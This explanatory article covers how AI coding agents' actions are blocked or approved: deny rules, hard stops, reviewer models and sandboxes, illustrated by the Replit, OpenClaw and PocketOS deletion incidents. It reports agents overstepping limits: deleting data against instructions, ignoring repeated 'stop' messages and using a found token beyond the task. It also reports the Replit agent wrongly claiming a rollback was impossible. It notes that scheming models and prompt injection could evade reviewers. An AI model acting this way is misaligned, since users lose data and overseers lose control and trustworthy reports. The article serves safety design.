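# Hard stops and approval settings in autonomous AI agents

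## How an agent's actions are blocked, approved or let through

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that can act on the model's output. The model produces only text, and some of that text is a request to use a tool, for example to open a file, fetch a web page or run a shell command. The program then carries out the request or refuses it. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes Agent commonly run on a developer's own machine, with access to the developer's files and passwords.

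A single shell command can erase a disk or publish a secret, so these programs check requests before running them. Users can adjust some of the checks, mainly through the *permission mode*, a setting that determines which actions the agent may take without asking. The modes range from strict ones, in which the user approves almost every step, to a *skip-approvals mode*, in which almost everything runs without a prompt. It is called YOLO mode in Hermes Agent, bypass permissions in Claude Code and full access in Codex. A *hard stop* is a rule that blocks an action in every permission mode, and no setting can turn it off.

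### One command, from request to execution

Suppose a developer is working in a folder that holds several websites and asks Claude Code to free up some disk space. The model requests `rm -rf old-site`. On a Mac or Linux machine, this command deletes the folder `old-site` and its contents without asking for confirmation or moving them to the trash. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks such a request in a fixed order (details here are as of late November 2026).

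According to Anthropic, the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in a prompt or a project's notes file affect only what the model tries to do. Before each tool call, the program first runs any hooks, which are scripts that a user or an administrator has attached. A hook can refuse the call, but if it approves, the permission rules still apply.

Users or administrators set *allow, ask and deny rules*, which let a matching action run, force a prompt for it, or block it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Deny and ask rules apply even in skip-approvals mode. A narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule, so a deny rule covering every command that begins with `rm` blocks them all, even if an allow rule matches one of them.

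A hard stop has to block a command before anything can approve it. Claude Code has no hard stop for `rm -rf old-site`. But if PowerShell's `Remove-Item`, the Windows counterpart of `rm`, targets the whole `C:\` drive or the user's home folder, Claude Code denies the command in every mode without asking. Hermes Agent also has a fixed blocklist that stays on when approvals are off, according to Nous Research's *Security*.

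If no rule has yet decided whether the command can run, the next step depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, the command runs if it matches an allow rule and otherwise triggers a prompt. In the mode that accepts file edits, it runs because the folder is inside the developer's working directory. It also runs in skip-approvals mode. The last two cases are examples of *auto-approval*, in which a mode, a stored rule or a reviewer model lets an action run without a human answer.

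A *reviewer model* is a second AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. Claude Code uses one in its auto mode, which Anthropic made the starting mode for all interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in version 2.1.283. Unlike a rule, the reviewer can compare the command with what the developer asked for. By default, it blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The developer's request to "free up some disk space" does not name `old-site`, so the block should stand. The reviewer could have allowed the deletion if the developer had written "delete old-site".

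Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports two error rates for this sort of check. The *false negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions the check lets through, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks. A check that approved everything would have a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100%. Because nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, even a small false positive rate matters. At a rate of 1%, a check would block 100 of every 10,000 harmless actions.

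In an *unattended run*, meaning a scheduled, scripted or remotely triggered session, nobody can answer an approval prompt. Claude Code's scripted runs deny a call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook or another configured approver has allowed it. Hermes Agent by default waits 300 seconds for a reply to a prompt and then denies the command. Blocking an action when a check gets no answer or cannot decide is called *failing closed*. Claude Code also fails closed when its reviewer model returns no verdict.

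Once an approved command is running, a *sandbox*, if there is one, limits what it can reach. The operating system or a container enforces these limits. Permission rules match the text of a command, so the same operation written differently can get past them, whereas a sandbox constrains the running process and any programs it starts. A sandbox would help against a command aimed at the developer's folders elsewhere on the disk. It would not protect `old-site`, because the agent needs to write in the working directory, and a process that can write there can also delete there.

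According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex starts commands inside a sandbox without a prompt and asks for approval only when a command needs to go beyond it, for instance to use the network. The user then decides, or a reviewer model does if the user has chosen one. Neither reviews what the agent does inside the sandbox. Full access combines a policy of never asking for approval with a setting that turns the sandbox off.

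### Four reasons for a dangerous action

How much a layer helps depends on why the agent made the request. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

*Overeagerness* is when an agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked for a cleanup of old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. Anthropic notes that this behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving.

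An *honest mistake* is a wrong belief about what an action will affect. For example, the agent treats a database as a test copy when other people are using it, or a branch as its own when it belongs to a colleague. Anthropic's log also has a case close to this, in which an agent told to "cancel my job" searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

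In a *prompt injection* attack, someone tries to redirect the agent by planting instructions in material it reads, such as a web page, a file or another program's output. The attacker does not need access to the user's machine.

A *misaligned model* pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests each new model for misalignment.

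A block works the same way whatever led the agent to issue the command, but designers do aim some layers at particular causes. Anthropic tuned its reviewer model to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, the two causes for which it had real examples from internal testing. The reviewer treats anything the agent chose to do on its own initiative as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. To counter prompt injection, Anthropic added a separate scanner that checks what the agent is about to read and attaches a warning if the content looks like an attempt to take over the agent. Anthropic also keeps tool output away from the reviewer, so that text on a hostile web page cannot reach it directly.

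OpenAI's reviewer has a similar scope. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested it on overeagerness and prompt injection, and they state that it should not be treated as protection against scheming, in which a model hides its intentions. A scheming model could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

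Hard stops and deny rules mostly guard against accidents. They match the usual form of a disastrous command, which a mistaken or overeager agent tends to produce, but an agent under an attacker's control may use another form. Nous Research acknowledges a similar limit in the related rules that keep Hermes Agent's file-editing tools away from passwords and keys, saying that they reduce accidental damage but do not contain a hostile or compromised agent. The sandbox is the layer best suited to prompt injection and to a misaligned model, because its limits hold even after the agent's judgement has failed. It is less useful against the overeager deletion of `old-site`.

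A person reviewing an approval prompt could in principle catch all four, because they know what the task was. Whether they do depends on how closely they pay attention, and Claude Code users accept 93% of the prompts they see.

### Who can lift a rule

The word "unconditional" can mislead when applied to an agent's rules. A deny rule in Claude Code blocks its command in every permission mode, but the person who wrote the rule can delete it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the general problem. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can get at a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change the record of who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that record, and so on. Asking the same questions about an agent's rules reveals successive levels of control over them.

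| Who can lift the rule | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, without changing the program's code | Claude Code's refusal to run `Remove-Item` on system folders | A different version of the program |
| An administrator | A Codex requirement that rules out full access | An edit to the organisation's policy |
| The user, before launch | Claude Code's bar on entering skip-approvals mode from a session that started without it | A restart with the right flag |
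| The user, during a session | Ordinary approval prompts in Claude Code and Hermes Agent | A keystroke or a short typed command |
| The agent itself | "Don't push anything yet", as an instruction in the conversation | The agent's failure to follow it |

Only the top row holds hard stops. The row below it holds *managed settings*, which an administrator fixes and an ordinary user cannot override. The label on a product's settings page doesn't reliably show which settings qualify. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, in its June 2026 version, describes both "requirements" and "managed defaults". The requirements are managed settings by this definition, but users can change the managed defaults during a session, and Codex restores them only at the next launch. On a personal laptop, the administrator and the user are usually the same person, so managed settings offer much less protection there.

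A switch that works only at launch has one clear advantage over a switch inside the session: nobody can flip it halfway through a frustrating task. Claude Code has several launch-only switches. One of them, new in version 2.1.311, removes a prompt that otherwise appears before certain destructive deletions, even in skip-approvals mode. That prompt therefore belongs on the third rung, although to most users it will look as if it belongs on the first.

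A code repository can include its own settings file, so an agent's settings may come from a stranger whose repository the developer downloaded. Anthropic's Claude Code ignores a project settings file that tries to turn on skip-approvals mode. A project's allow rules take effect only after the user accepts a dialog trusting the folder. Its deny and ask rules don't require this step because they can only restrict the agent.

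Deny rules that users write for themselves are on the fourth rung. Since version 2.1.234, a user can remove one while the agent is working, and the change applies from the agent's next tool call. On a machine with no managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login, a type of extension that Anthropic calls a mod can approve a tool call that a deny rule would block.

An instruction given only in conversation is the weakest kind of block, and it is easy to rely on one by accident. In auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer treats "don't push" as a reason to block a push, but it rereads that instruction from the conversation each time, and the instruction can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation. Anthropic advises anyone who wants a guarantee to write a deny rule. A written rule can be just as weak if the agent can edit the file that holds it. Claude Code guards against this by protecting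 its own configuration folder, so an allow rule in a settings file does not pre-approve writes there. Skip-approvals mode removes this protection.

### What each kind of rule gives up

A fixed rule works as well on the hundredth command of the day as on the first, and a bad line in a configuration file does not turn it off. However, it ignores the purpose of a command. In every mode, Claude Code denies a `Remove-Item` command whose target ends in a wildcard. It blocks `Remove-Item dist\*`, which typically deletes build files that a developer can regenerate in a minute, just as it blocks a wildcard deletion in a folder of irreplaceable photographs, even if the developer explains why the command is safe.

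Fixed rules of this kind also fit poorly with *fail-safe defaults*, an older principle of computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as denying access by default and granting it only under identified conditions. They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows something it shouldn't and may go unnoticed. A blocklist is a list of prohibitions. It can be a sensible last resort, but any command mistakenly left off it will run unless another layer, such as a strict permission mode or a sandbox, refuses by default.

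The companion principle, *complete mediation*, requires that every access to every object be checked for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The "don't ask again" option on a permission prompt is such a remembered result, and it can stay in effect after the user revokes it. If a user deletes an entry from Hermes Agent's permanent list of approved commands, a session already running may keep applying it until a restart.

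Adjustable rules can distinguish between cases that fixed rules treat the same. The developer at the approval prompt knows whether `old-site` has a backup, and OpenAI's reviewer model will approve a nominally risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. Trębacz and colleagues say this approach gives up determinism for expressivity. They found cases where testers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

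The larger weakness is that people can switch off adjustable rules, and strict settings give them a reason to. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who tire of interruptions and give the agent full access, and others who approve commands without understanding them. Some write allow rules so broad that little is left to review. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with the word `python`, which covers almost anything a program can do. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session with approvals skipped.

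## Deleted data: incidents where the limit was only an instruction

In three well-documented incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent deleted data after its user had told it in writing to ask first. Each user believed a limit was in place, but the limit was only text that the model read. No program checked the agent's commands against it.

### Replit's code freeze, July 2025

Replit is a service for building and publishing web applications by describing them to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an application with it. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he was delighted with the tool until 18 July, when he began posting about a deleted database.

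Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes a running system. The freeze consisted of instructions to the agent. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the project file `replit.md` also contained instructions to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, from Lemkin's company SaaStr, counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. Replit had no mode in which the agent could discuss the project but not change it, so any question Lemkin asked during the freeze went to an agent that could run commands.

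According to the agent's explanation, it ran `npm run db:push` after database queries came back empty. `npm run` starts a script defined by the project, and one named `db:push` usually changes a database's structure to match the application's code. At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and the live application, so there was no separate test copy for the command to run on. The database had held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

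The agent's explanation may be inaccurate, because a model asked why it did something generates a plausible answer, not a record of what happened. If the database already looked empty before the command ran, either the queries were faulty or the records were already gone. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but he tried one and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. According to heise online, Lemkin described the application as a demo that held real data and estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

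On 20 July Lemkin wrote that there was no way to enforce a freeze in applications like Replit. He said the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company promised a planning-only mode and began giving each application separate development and production databases. According to the software company Tessl, the agent in the released planning mode proposes a plan and starts building only when the user presses a button. SaaStr doubted that this would amount to a real freeze, and the mode restrains the agent only while the user stays in it.

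The separate databases matter more because they protect live data even when the agent ignores its instructions. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent now cannot modify the production database, and for most applications it reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent's work can still affect live data when the user publishes a new version, because changes to the structure of the development database, including any columns the agent has removed, carry over to the production database. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for approval, so protection at that stage depends on a person reading the prompt.

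### OpenClaw and the inbox, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct by chat message. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced posts in which Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described what happened when she connected OpenClaw to her email. She asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she gave the agent her real inbox, it began deleting messages in bulk.

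In Yue's screenshot, she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone and ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She did not name a permission mode in her posts, but the screenshot shows the agent running commands one after another without asking for approval.

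Accounts of the loss differ. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it tried to delete them. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so if the commands moved the emails there, as their comments described, Yue could probably have restored most of them.

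Yue blamed *compaction*. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the program condenses the earlier part and continues from the shorter version. According to the documentation for a version released that month (OpenClaw, 2026), compaction is on by default, and the program may then retry the original request from the condensed conversation. Yue's message contained a task and a restriction on it. If the condensed version kept only the task, the agent would have behaved much as it did.

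This is the most likely explanation, though nobody has published a log that proves it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files beforehand, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

Compaction also does not explain why the later messages failed, since they presumably arrived after it. In PC Gamer's *I had to RUN to my Mac mini*, another user points out that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. OpenClaw already had an enforced stop, but it responded only to certain exact phrases, and Yue did not type one. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). Two of her messages would now work,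 but "Stop don't do anything" probably still would not, because the program matches a phrase only when it is the whole message.

In VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a maintainer of the project advises users to keep lasting rules in files, which survive compaction, instead of typing them into the chat. The guide also warns that "Prompts aren't enforcement". The next incident supports this warning, because the agent broke rules that were in the project's configuration and could still quote them afterwards.

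### PocketOS's production database, April 2026

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. His *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how the company lost its production database on Friday 24 April 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It came across a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. The agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single web request, which deleted the volume holding the production database in nine seconds.

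Crane had relied on Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own safety rules. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them, and a rule in capitals against guessing. It then wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that account is right, the agent was overeager, because nobody had asked for a deletion, and it also made an honest mistake about what the deletion would affect.

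A program that enforced the first of these rules literally would have allowed the request, because deleting a Railway volume is not a command in git, the program that tracks versions of code. The second rule is too vague for any program to enforce.

Crane does not say which permission mode Cursor was in. According to a reply in *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum, the agent runs a command without confirmation if the Auto-Run setting is on or the command is on the user's allowlist. One of these probably applied, since Crane does not mention anyone approving the request. Crane also cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the program enforced Plan Mode. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent replied to the message, acknowledging it, and then ran more commands. So a mode that the program is supposed to enforce can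 also fail, although a company can find and fix such a bug.

Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered everything, according to its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

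Crane and Abdelwahab print the same command and agree on what the agent did, but they disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, did not know it could delete storage, and argues that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens and that this one had access to the whole account, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

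Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API, which scripts and agents use, deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour delay applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API, which it announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). It now delays backup deletions too.

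### Why an instruction is not a hard stop

A deny rule and an instruction can forbid the same action, but the program enforces only the rule. The instruction is part of the text the model uses to generate its next request, along with the task, the files it has read and the last error message. It makes a forbidden request less likely, but if the model makes one anyway, nothing checks it against the instruction.

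The model may misjudge an instruction even when it is still in its context. "Ask before doing anything destructive" works only if the model recognises an action as destructive, and the PocketOS agent, by its own account, thought it was deleting something in a test environment. A conditional instruction such as "wait until I review before deploying" also requires the model to judge whether the review has happened. Anthropic has partly addressed this problem in Claude Code's auto mode, where a boundary stated by the user stays in force until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent concludes that the condition has been met.

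If compaction removes the message that stated a boundary, neither the agent nor the reviewer model has any record of the limit, so the agent has no reason to stop and ask. Compaction is more likely during long tasks, which is also when a user is most likely to have stopped watching. A deny rule survives compaction because the program stores it outside the conversation.

But such a rule has to describe something a program can recognise, like a tool or the opening words of a command. In a product with these rules, Yue could have denied the mail program's delete command, and Lemkin could have denied file edits and shell commands during the freeze. Crane could not have turned "never guess" into such a rule. Instructions are still useful because they are easy to write and cover cases that nobody has thought to list. They also work most of the time, which is partly why people come to trust them.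 Yue called her error a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after weeks of success with the test inbox.

### What would have stopped each deletion

The table gives a judgement on four safeguards, assuming that each had been switched on and had worked as designed.

| Safeguard | Replit | OpenClaw | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of dangerous shell commands | No | No | No |
| Approval prompt | Probably, because of the freeze | Yes | Perhaps |
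| Sandbox | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if it hid the token or blocked Railway's address |
| Narrower credentials | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the token was limited |

The blocklist fails in all three cases because the data was in a database or an online service and the commands were ordinary. One started a project script, another ran a mail program, and the third used `curl`, a common tool for sending web requests. Hermes Agent's fixed blocklist lists shell commands, and Claude Code's special check for deleting important folders covers only `rm` and `rmdir`. An administrator could add Railway's delete operation to a deny rule, but would have to know its name beforehand and do the same for every other service the company uses. Denying `curl` or `npm run` altogether would constantly interrupt ordinary work.

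An approval prompt would have suited Yue best, since she thought she already had one. Any prompt during the freeze would have warned Lemkin, even though `npm run db:push` looks harmless to someone who is not a developer. It is less clear whether a prompt would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The request contained the word `volumeDelete`, which an attentive reader would have questioned, but it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and did not mention production. Someone who shared the agent's belief that this was a staging volume might have approved it.

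A reviewer model might have handled that request better. By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks an agent from deleting a data store that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. The reviewer can apply that rule without knowing whether the data store is in staging or production.

Sandboxes protect the machine the agent runs on. Replit's agent had a working connection to the database, and OpenClaw needed access to the mailbox to do what Yue had asked. A sandbox that allowed those connections would also have allowed the deletions. At PocketOS, a sandbox could have kept the agent from reading the unrelated file that contained the token, or from contacting Railway. Blocking Railway would have been awkward, though, because the team's systems run on it.

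Narrower credentials are the closest to a general solution. Replit adopted a form of this when it removed the agent's write access to production. Yue's agent only had to make suggestions, so read-only access to her mail would have been enough, but she would have had to carry out the suggestions herself or grant a second permission later.

The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited to a workspace, a project or an environment within it. A token limited to staging would have protected PocketOS's production database. But Crane's token was for managing web domains, which a company mostly needs to do in production, and a token limited to production could presumably still have deleted the volume there. Crane asks for a token limited by operation, which could change domains and do nothing else.

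Railway's 48-hour recovery window applies regardless of the caller's token or the agent's mode. It does not prevent the deletion, so an application that loses its database still goes down. Somebody must also notice the deletion in time. Crane was at work and contacted Railway within ten minutes, but if an unattended agent deleted a rarely used volume on a Friday evening, the window could close before anyone noticed.

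## Hermes Agent: a fixed blocklist that stays on when approvals are off

A blocklist of shell commands guards against accidents in which the agent destroys the machine it is running on. It would not have saved the data in any of the three incidents above. Hermes Agent is open source, so anyone can read its blocklist and the developers' comments explaining what belongs on it.

People give Hermes Agent tasks in a terminal, a desktop app or a messaging service such as Telegram. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, the agent is not tied to one model provider, and users can switch models partway through a task. The checks are part of the program, so they stay the same when the model changes. This section describes the settings as documented in late November 2026, when Releasebot's *Nous Research Release Notes* (2026) listed a test build of version 0.23.4. The code details date from July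 2026 and may have changed since.

### The order of the checks

Suppose the developer with the folder of websites is using Hermes Agent, and the model requests `rm -rf old-site`. The program first compares the command with its fixed list, which Nous Research calls the *hardline blocklist*. The list blocks commands that delete the whole disk, a system folder or the user's entire home folder. It doesn't block deleting an ordinary project folder, so the command goes on to the next check.

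That check applies deny rules that the user adds to a configuration file; there are none by default. Each rule is a pattern in which an asterisk stands for any text. For example, `git push --force*` blocks `git push --force origin main`, which can overwrite other people's work on a shared server, but not the ordinary `git push origin main`. When a rule matches, nothing runs, and the agent receives an error with an instruction not to retry or rephrase the command. The program enforces the block but not the instruction against rephrasing.

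The program checks the approval mode last. If approvals are `off`, the command runs. In the other two modes, the program compares the command with a longer list of dangerous patterns, and `rm -rf old-site` matches the one for deleting folders. In `manual` mode, the program then prompts the developer for approval. In `smart` mode, the default, a reviewer model approves commands it classifies as low-risk, denies those it classifies as dangerous, and leaves uncertain cases to the developer.

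Manual mode prompts for approval only when a command matches an entry on the longer list, so it is less strict than its name suggests. According to Nous Research, a web request that sends a password or key in its body triggers a prompt, but one that carries an access token in its header, the usual way to log in to an online service, does not. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume would therefore probably have run in manual mode without anyone seeing it. `npm run db:push`, the command in the Replit incident, is not on the list either.

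### Twelve patterns that always block

In July 2026, Nous Research's *Dangerous command approval* source file contained 12 patterns on the blocklist and about 70 that only trigger a prompt. The table compares the main entries.

| Kind of action | Blocked in every mode | Triggers a prompt, unless approvals are off |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting folders | The whole disk, a system folder, the entire home folder | Any other folder and its contents |
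| Writing to disks | Formatting a disk, overwriting a physical disk | Copying data into a disk image file |
| Stopping programs | Killing every process, fork bombs | Force-killing programs by name |
| Power and services | Shutdown and reboot | Stopping or restarting a service or container |
| Databases | Nothing | SQL `DROP` and `TRUNCATE`, and `DELETE` without a condition |
| Version control | Nothing | Forced pushes, hard resets, deleting untracked files |

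A fork bomb is a short program that keeps copying itself until the computer freezes. According to its documentation, Nous Research blocks fork bombs because the machine then stays unusable until someone restarts it. It also blocks deleting from the root of the file system, which wipes everything, and formatting the main disk, which destroys the running system.

The documentation also lists a case that is not among the 12 patterns in the July code. The program blocks the agent from downloading a script from an untrusted address and running it at the top level of the file system, because Nous Research considers this too open to attack to allow even with approval. Elsewhere, running a downloaded script directly only triggers an approval prompt.

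The blocklist still applies when approvals are turned off or a scheduled job is set to approve everything. Nous Research's *Tests for the unconditional hardline command blocklist* contains automated tests that try blocked commands under each of these settings and fail if one gets through. The blocklist also applies despite an earlier "always allow" answer. Otherwise, a user's permanent approval for deleting folders would extend to the whole disk. The program checks the blocklist before it looks at any approval, and no flag can override it.

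Some people need these commands, for instance to run a system that wipes and reinstalls machines. Nous Research advises running them outside the agent, and the error message includes the same advice. This takes a minute in another terminal window for someone sitting at the machine. It is harder for someone directing the agent from a phone, who may have no other way to reach the machine.

### Why dropping a database is not on the blocklist

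According to a comment in the code, the blocklist is for "only things with no recovery path". The developers believe that a user who turns approvals off trusts the agent with their files and services, but not to wipe the disk or power off the machine. Damaging operations that the developers consider recoverable stay on the prompt list. An automated test fails if the blocklist grows beyond 20 patterns, and a note beside it suggests that a twentieth pattern probably belongs on the prompt list.

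The two lists do not quite follow this criterion. The blocklist includes reboots, although most machines recover from one within minutes. `DROP` only triggers a prompt, even though it can permanently delete a database table that has no backup. The comment also gives `git reset --hard` as an example of a recoverable operation, but it discards uncommitted work, which git usually cannot restore.

Hermes Agent can make some of these losses recoverable. Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* describes checkpoints, which are copies of a project that the program saves before commands such as `rm` and `git reset`. A user can restore the whole project or a single file from a checkpoint. But checkpoints are off by default, so a user who turns off approvals without turning on checkpoints gets no prompt before these commands and has no copy to restore. Checkpoints cover only the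 project's files, so they would not bring back a remote database.

The lists make more sense if the developers also considered how often people have a good reason to run each command. Hardly anyone wants an agent to delete the root of the file system, so a fixed block on it rarely gets in the way. Programmers often delete build folders and drop test tables, and an agent that always refused would be of little use for that work. The text of a `DROP` command also doesn't show whether the table holds test data or customer records.

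Reboots are harder to explain this way, since people do ask for them. They are probably on the list because an agent cannot repair anything once it has shut down its own machine, and a remote server may need someone to turn it back on in person.

Nous Research has already made one fixed rule adjustable. Hermes Agent's file-editing tools used to refuse all changes to the folder where SSH, a program for logging in to other computers, keeps its keys and settings. Nous Research has since replaced the refusal with an approval prompt for the settings file, because that file contains no private keys and people often edit it. The tools still ask first because the settings can make SSH run other commands. They still refuse to change the keys.

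### When a fixed rule is wrong

The user cannot approve a command that the blocklist matches, even if the command is harmless. An earlier version matched the text `rm -rf /` even inside a quoted sentence, so developers could not have the agent open a pull request (a proposed code change) if the title mentioned that command. According to comments in the test file, one attempt to tighten the rules broke the project's own workflow in this way because a pull request title contained the word "reboot" in brackets.

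The tests now include a long list of harmless commands that must pass, such as searching a log for the word "shutdown", but they cannot cover every reasonable exception. The July code blocks formatting any disk, so a user could not have the agent format a spare USB stick. The November documentation describes the rule more narrowly, as a block on formatting the disk the running system is on.

The tests also record the opposite error, in which earlier versions did not recognise some equivalent forms of blocked commands and ran them when approvals were off. The developers have fixed the listed cases.

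The blocklist blocks a command if the program cannot determine where its quoted parts begin and end. Even a simple text search with a missing quotation mark is blocked, and the program returns an error saying the command is malformed. This rarely causes problems for the user, because a shell would normally reject the command too, and the agent can fix the quotation marks and try again. Letting the command through would be riskier, because the program would be approving text it could not parse.

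### What else stays on when approvals are off

Users can turn on YOLO mode, in which Hermes Agent skips approvals, in three ways. Typing `/yolo` in a chat turns it on for that chat only, and the setting survives a restart. Starting the program with the `--yolo` flag turns it on for all sessions of that process. Setting the approval mode to `off` in the configuration file turns it on for every chat and scheduled job under the same profile. In the terminal, a red banner at the start of the session and a label in the status bar show that the mode is on.

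User deny rules still apply in all these cases. Nous Research presents them as a way to let the agent do everything except a few named things. If the user deletes a rule from the configuration file, the rule stops applying immediately.

A separate guard prevents the agent from stopping the program that runs it. On messaging services, this program is called the gateway, and the operating system can be set to restart it whenever it stops. If the agent restarted the gateway, it would end its own session, perhaps before the command finished. It could then resume the same task and issue the same command again, in an endless loop. The guard blocks such commands even if the user approves them. It also blocks commands that would kill every Python program on the machine, because the gateway is one of them.

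On a Mac, this guard blocks more than it needs to. It refuses the usual commands for registering a background job because the program does not inspect what the job would do. Users therefore have to register even an unrelated nightly task from a separate terminal. Nous Research acknowledges that the rule is conservative.

Spending limits also apply when approvals are off. Hermes Agent can use outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents extra tools, and a user can limit how much a service may spend in one chat. A call that would exceed the limit triggers a prompt, and the program refuses the call if nobody can answer. Nous Research treats the limit as a budget the user has set, not as a safety prompt. The program also still needs approval to enter a stored payment card on a web page. Neither is a hard stop, because the user can approve the request.

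The July code also blocks the agent from guessing the password for `sudo`, the command that grants administrator rights on Mac and Linux machines. This block looks fixed, but it applies only while the user has not stored a password for the agent to use. With a stored password, the agent has no reason to guess.

### What "always" remembers

When Hermes Agent asks about a command in the terminal, the user can deny it, approve it once, approve it for the session or approve it always. The last two answers approve every command that matches the same pattern. If a developer answers "always" to `rm -rf old-site`, the program adds folder deletion to a permanent allowlist, even though the developer may have meant to approve deleting only that folder. The agent can then delete other folders without asking, in this session and later ones, unless the blocklist or a deny rule prevents it.

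Hermes Agent also has a command, `hermes approvals suggest`, that searches the past 90 days for flagged commands the user approved at least twice and proposes allowlist entries for them. It adds an entry only if the user selects it. It never proposes entries for the most destructive kinds of command, so it does not suggest allowing `rm` even if the user has approved `rm -rf build/` a hundred times.

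This is a sensible limit on a feature that suggests permissions based on past approvals, but it does not exclude everything on the prompt list. In the documentation's sample output, the feature suggests `git push *` based on 14 approvals. That pattern also matches forced pushes, which are on the prompt list because they rewrite shared history. A user who accepted the suggestion would need a deny rule to block forced pushes.

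### Inside a container, the blocklist is off

By default, Hermes Agent runs shell commands directly on the user's machine, but a setting can send them to a remote computer or a container instead. On a remote computer, all the checks still apply. In a container, the program skips the prompt list, because the container is supposed to protect the host machine from damage.

The blocklist is off in containers too, at least in the July code. According to a code comment, it applies only where a command can damage the host, and Nous Research tests that the program approves `rm -rf /` in four kinds of container. So no permission mode turns the blocklist off, but running commands in one of these containers does. User deny rules apply everywhere, so anyone who wants to block a particular command in a container has to write a rule for it.

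The container protects against some blocklisted commands better than the blocklist does. Hermes Agent's Docker containers allow at most 256 processes, so a fork bomb would stop spreading at that limit, however it was written. The blocklist can stop a fork bomb only by recognising it before the command runs.

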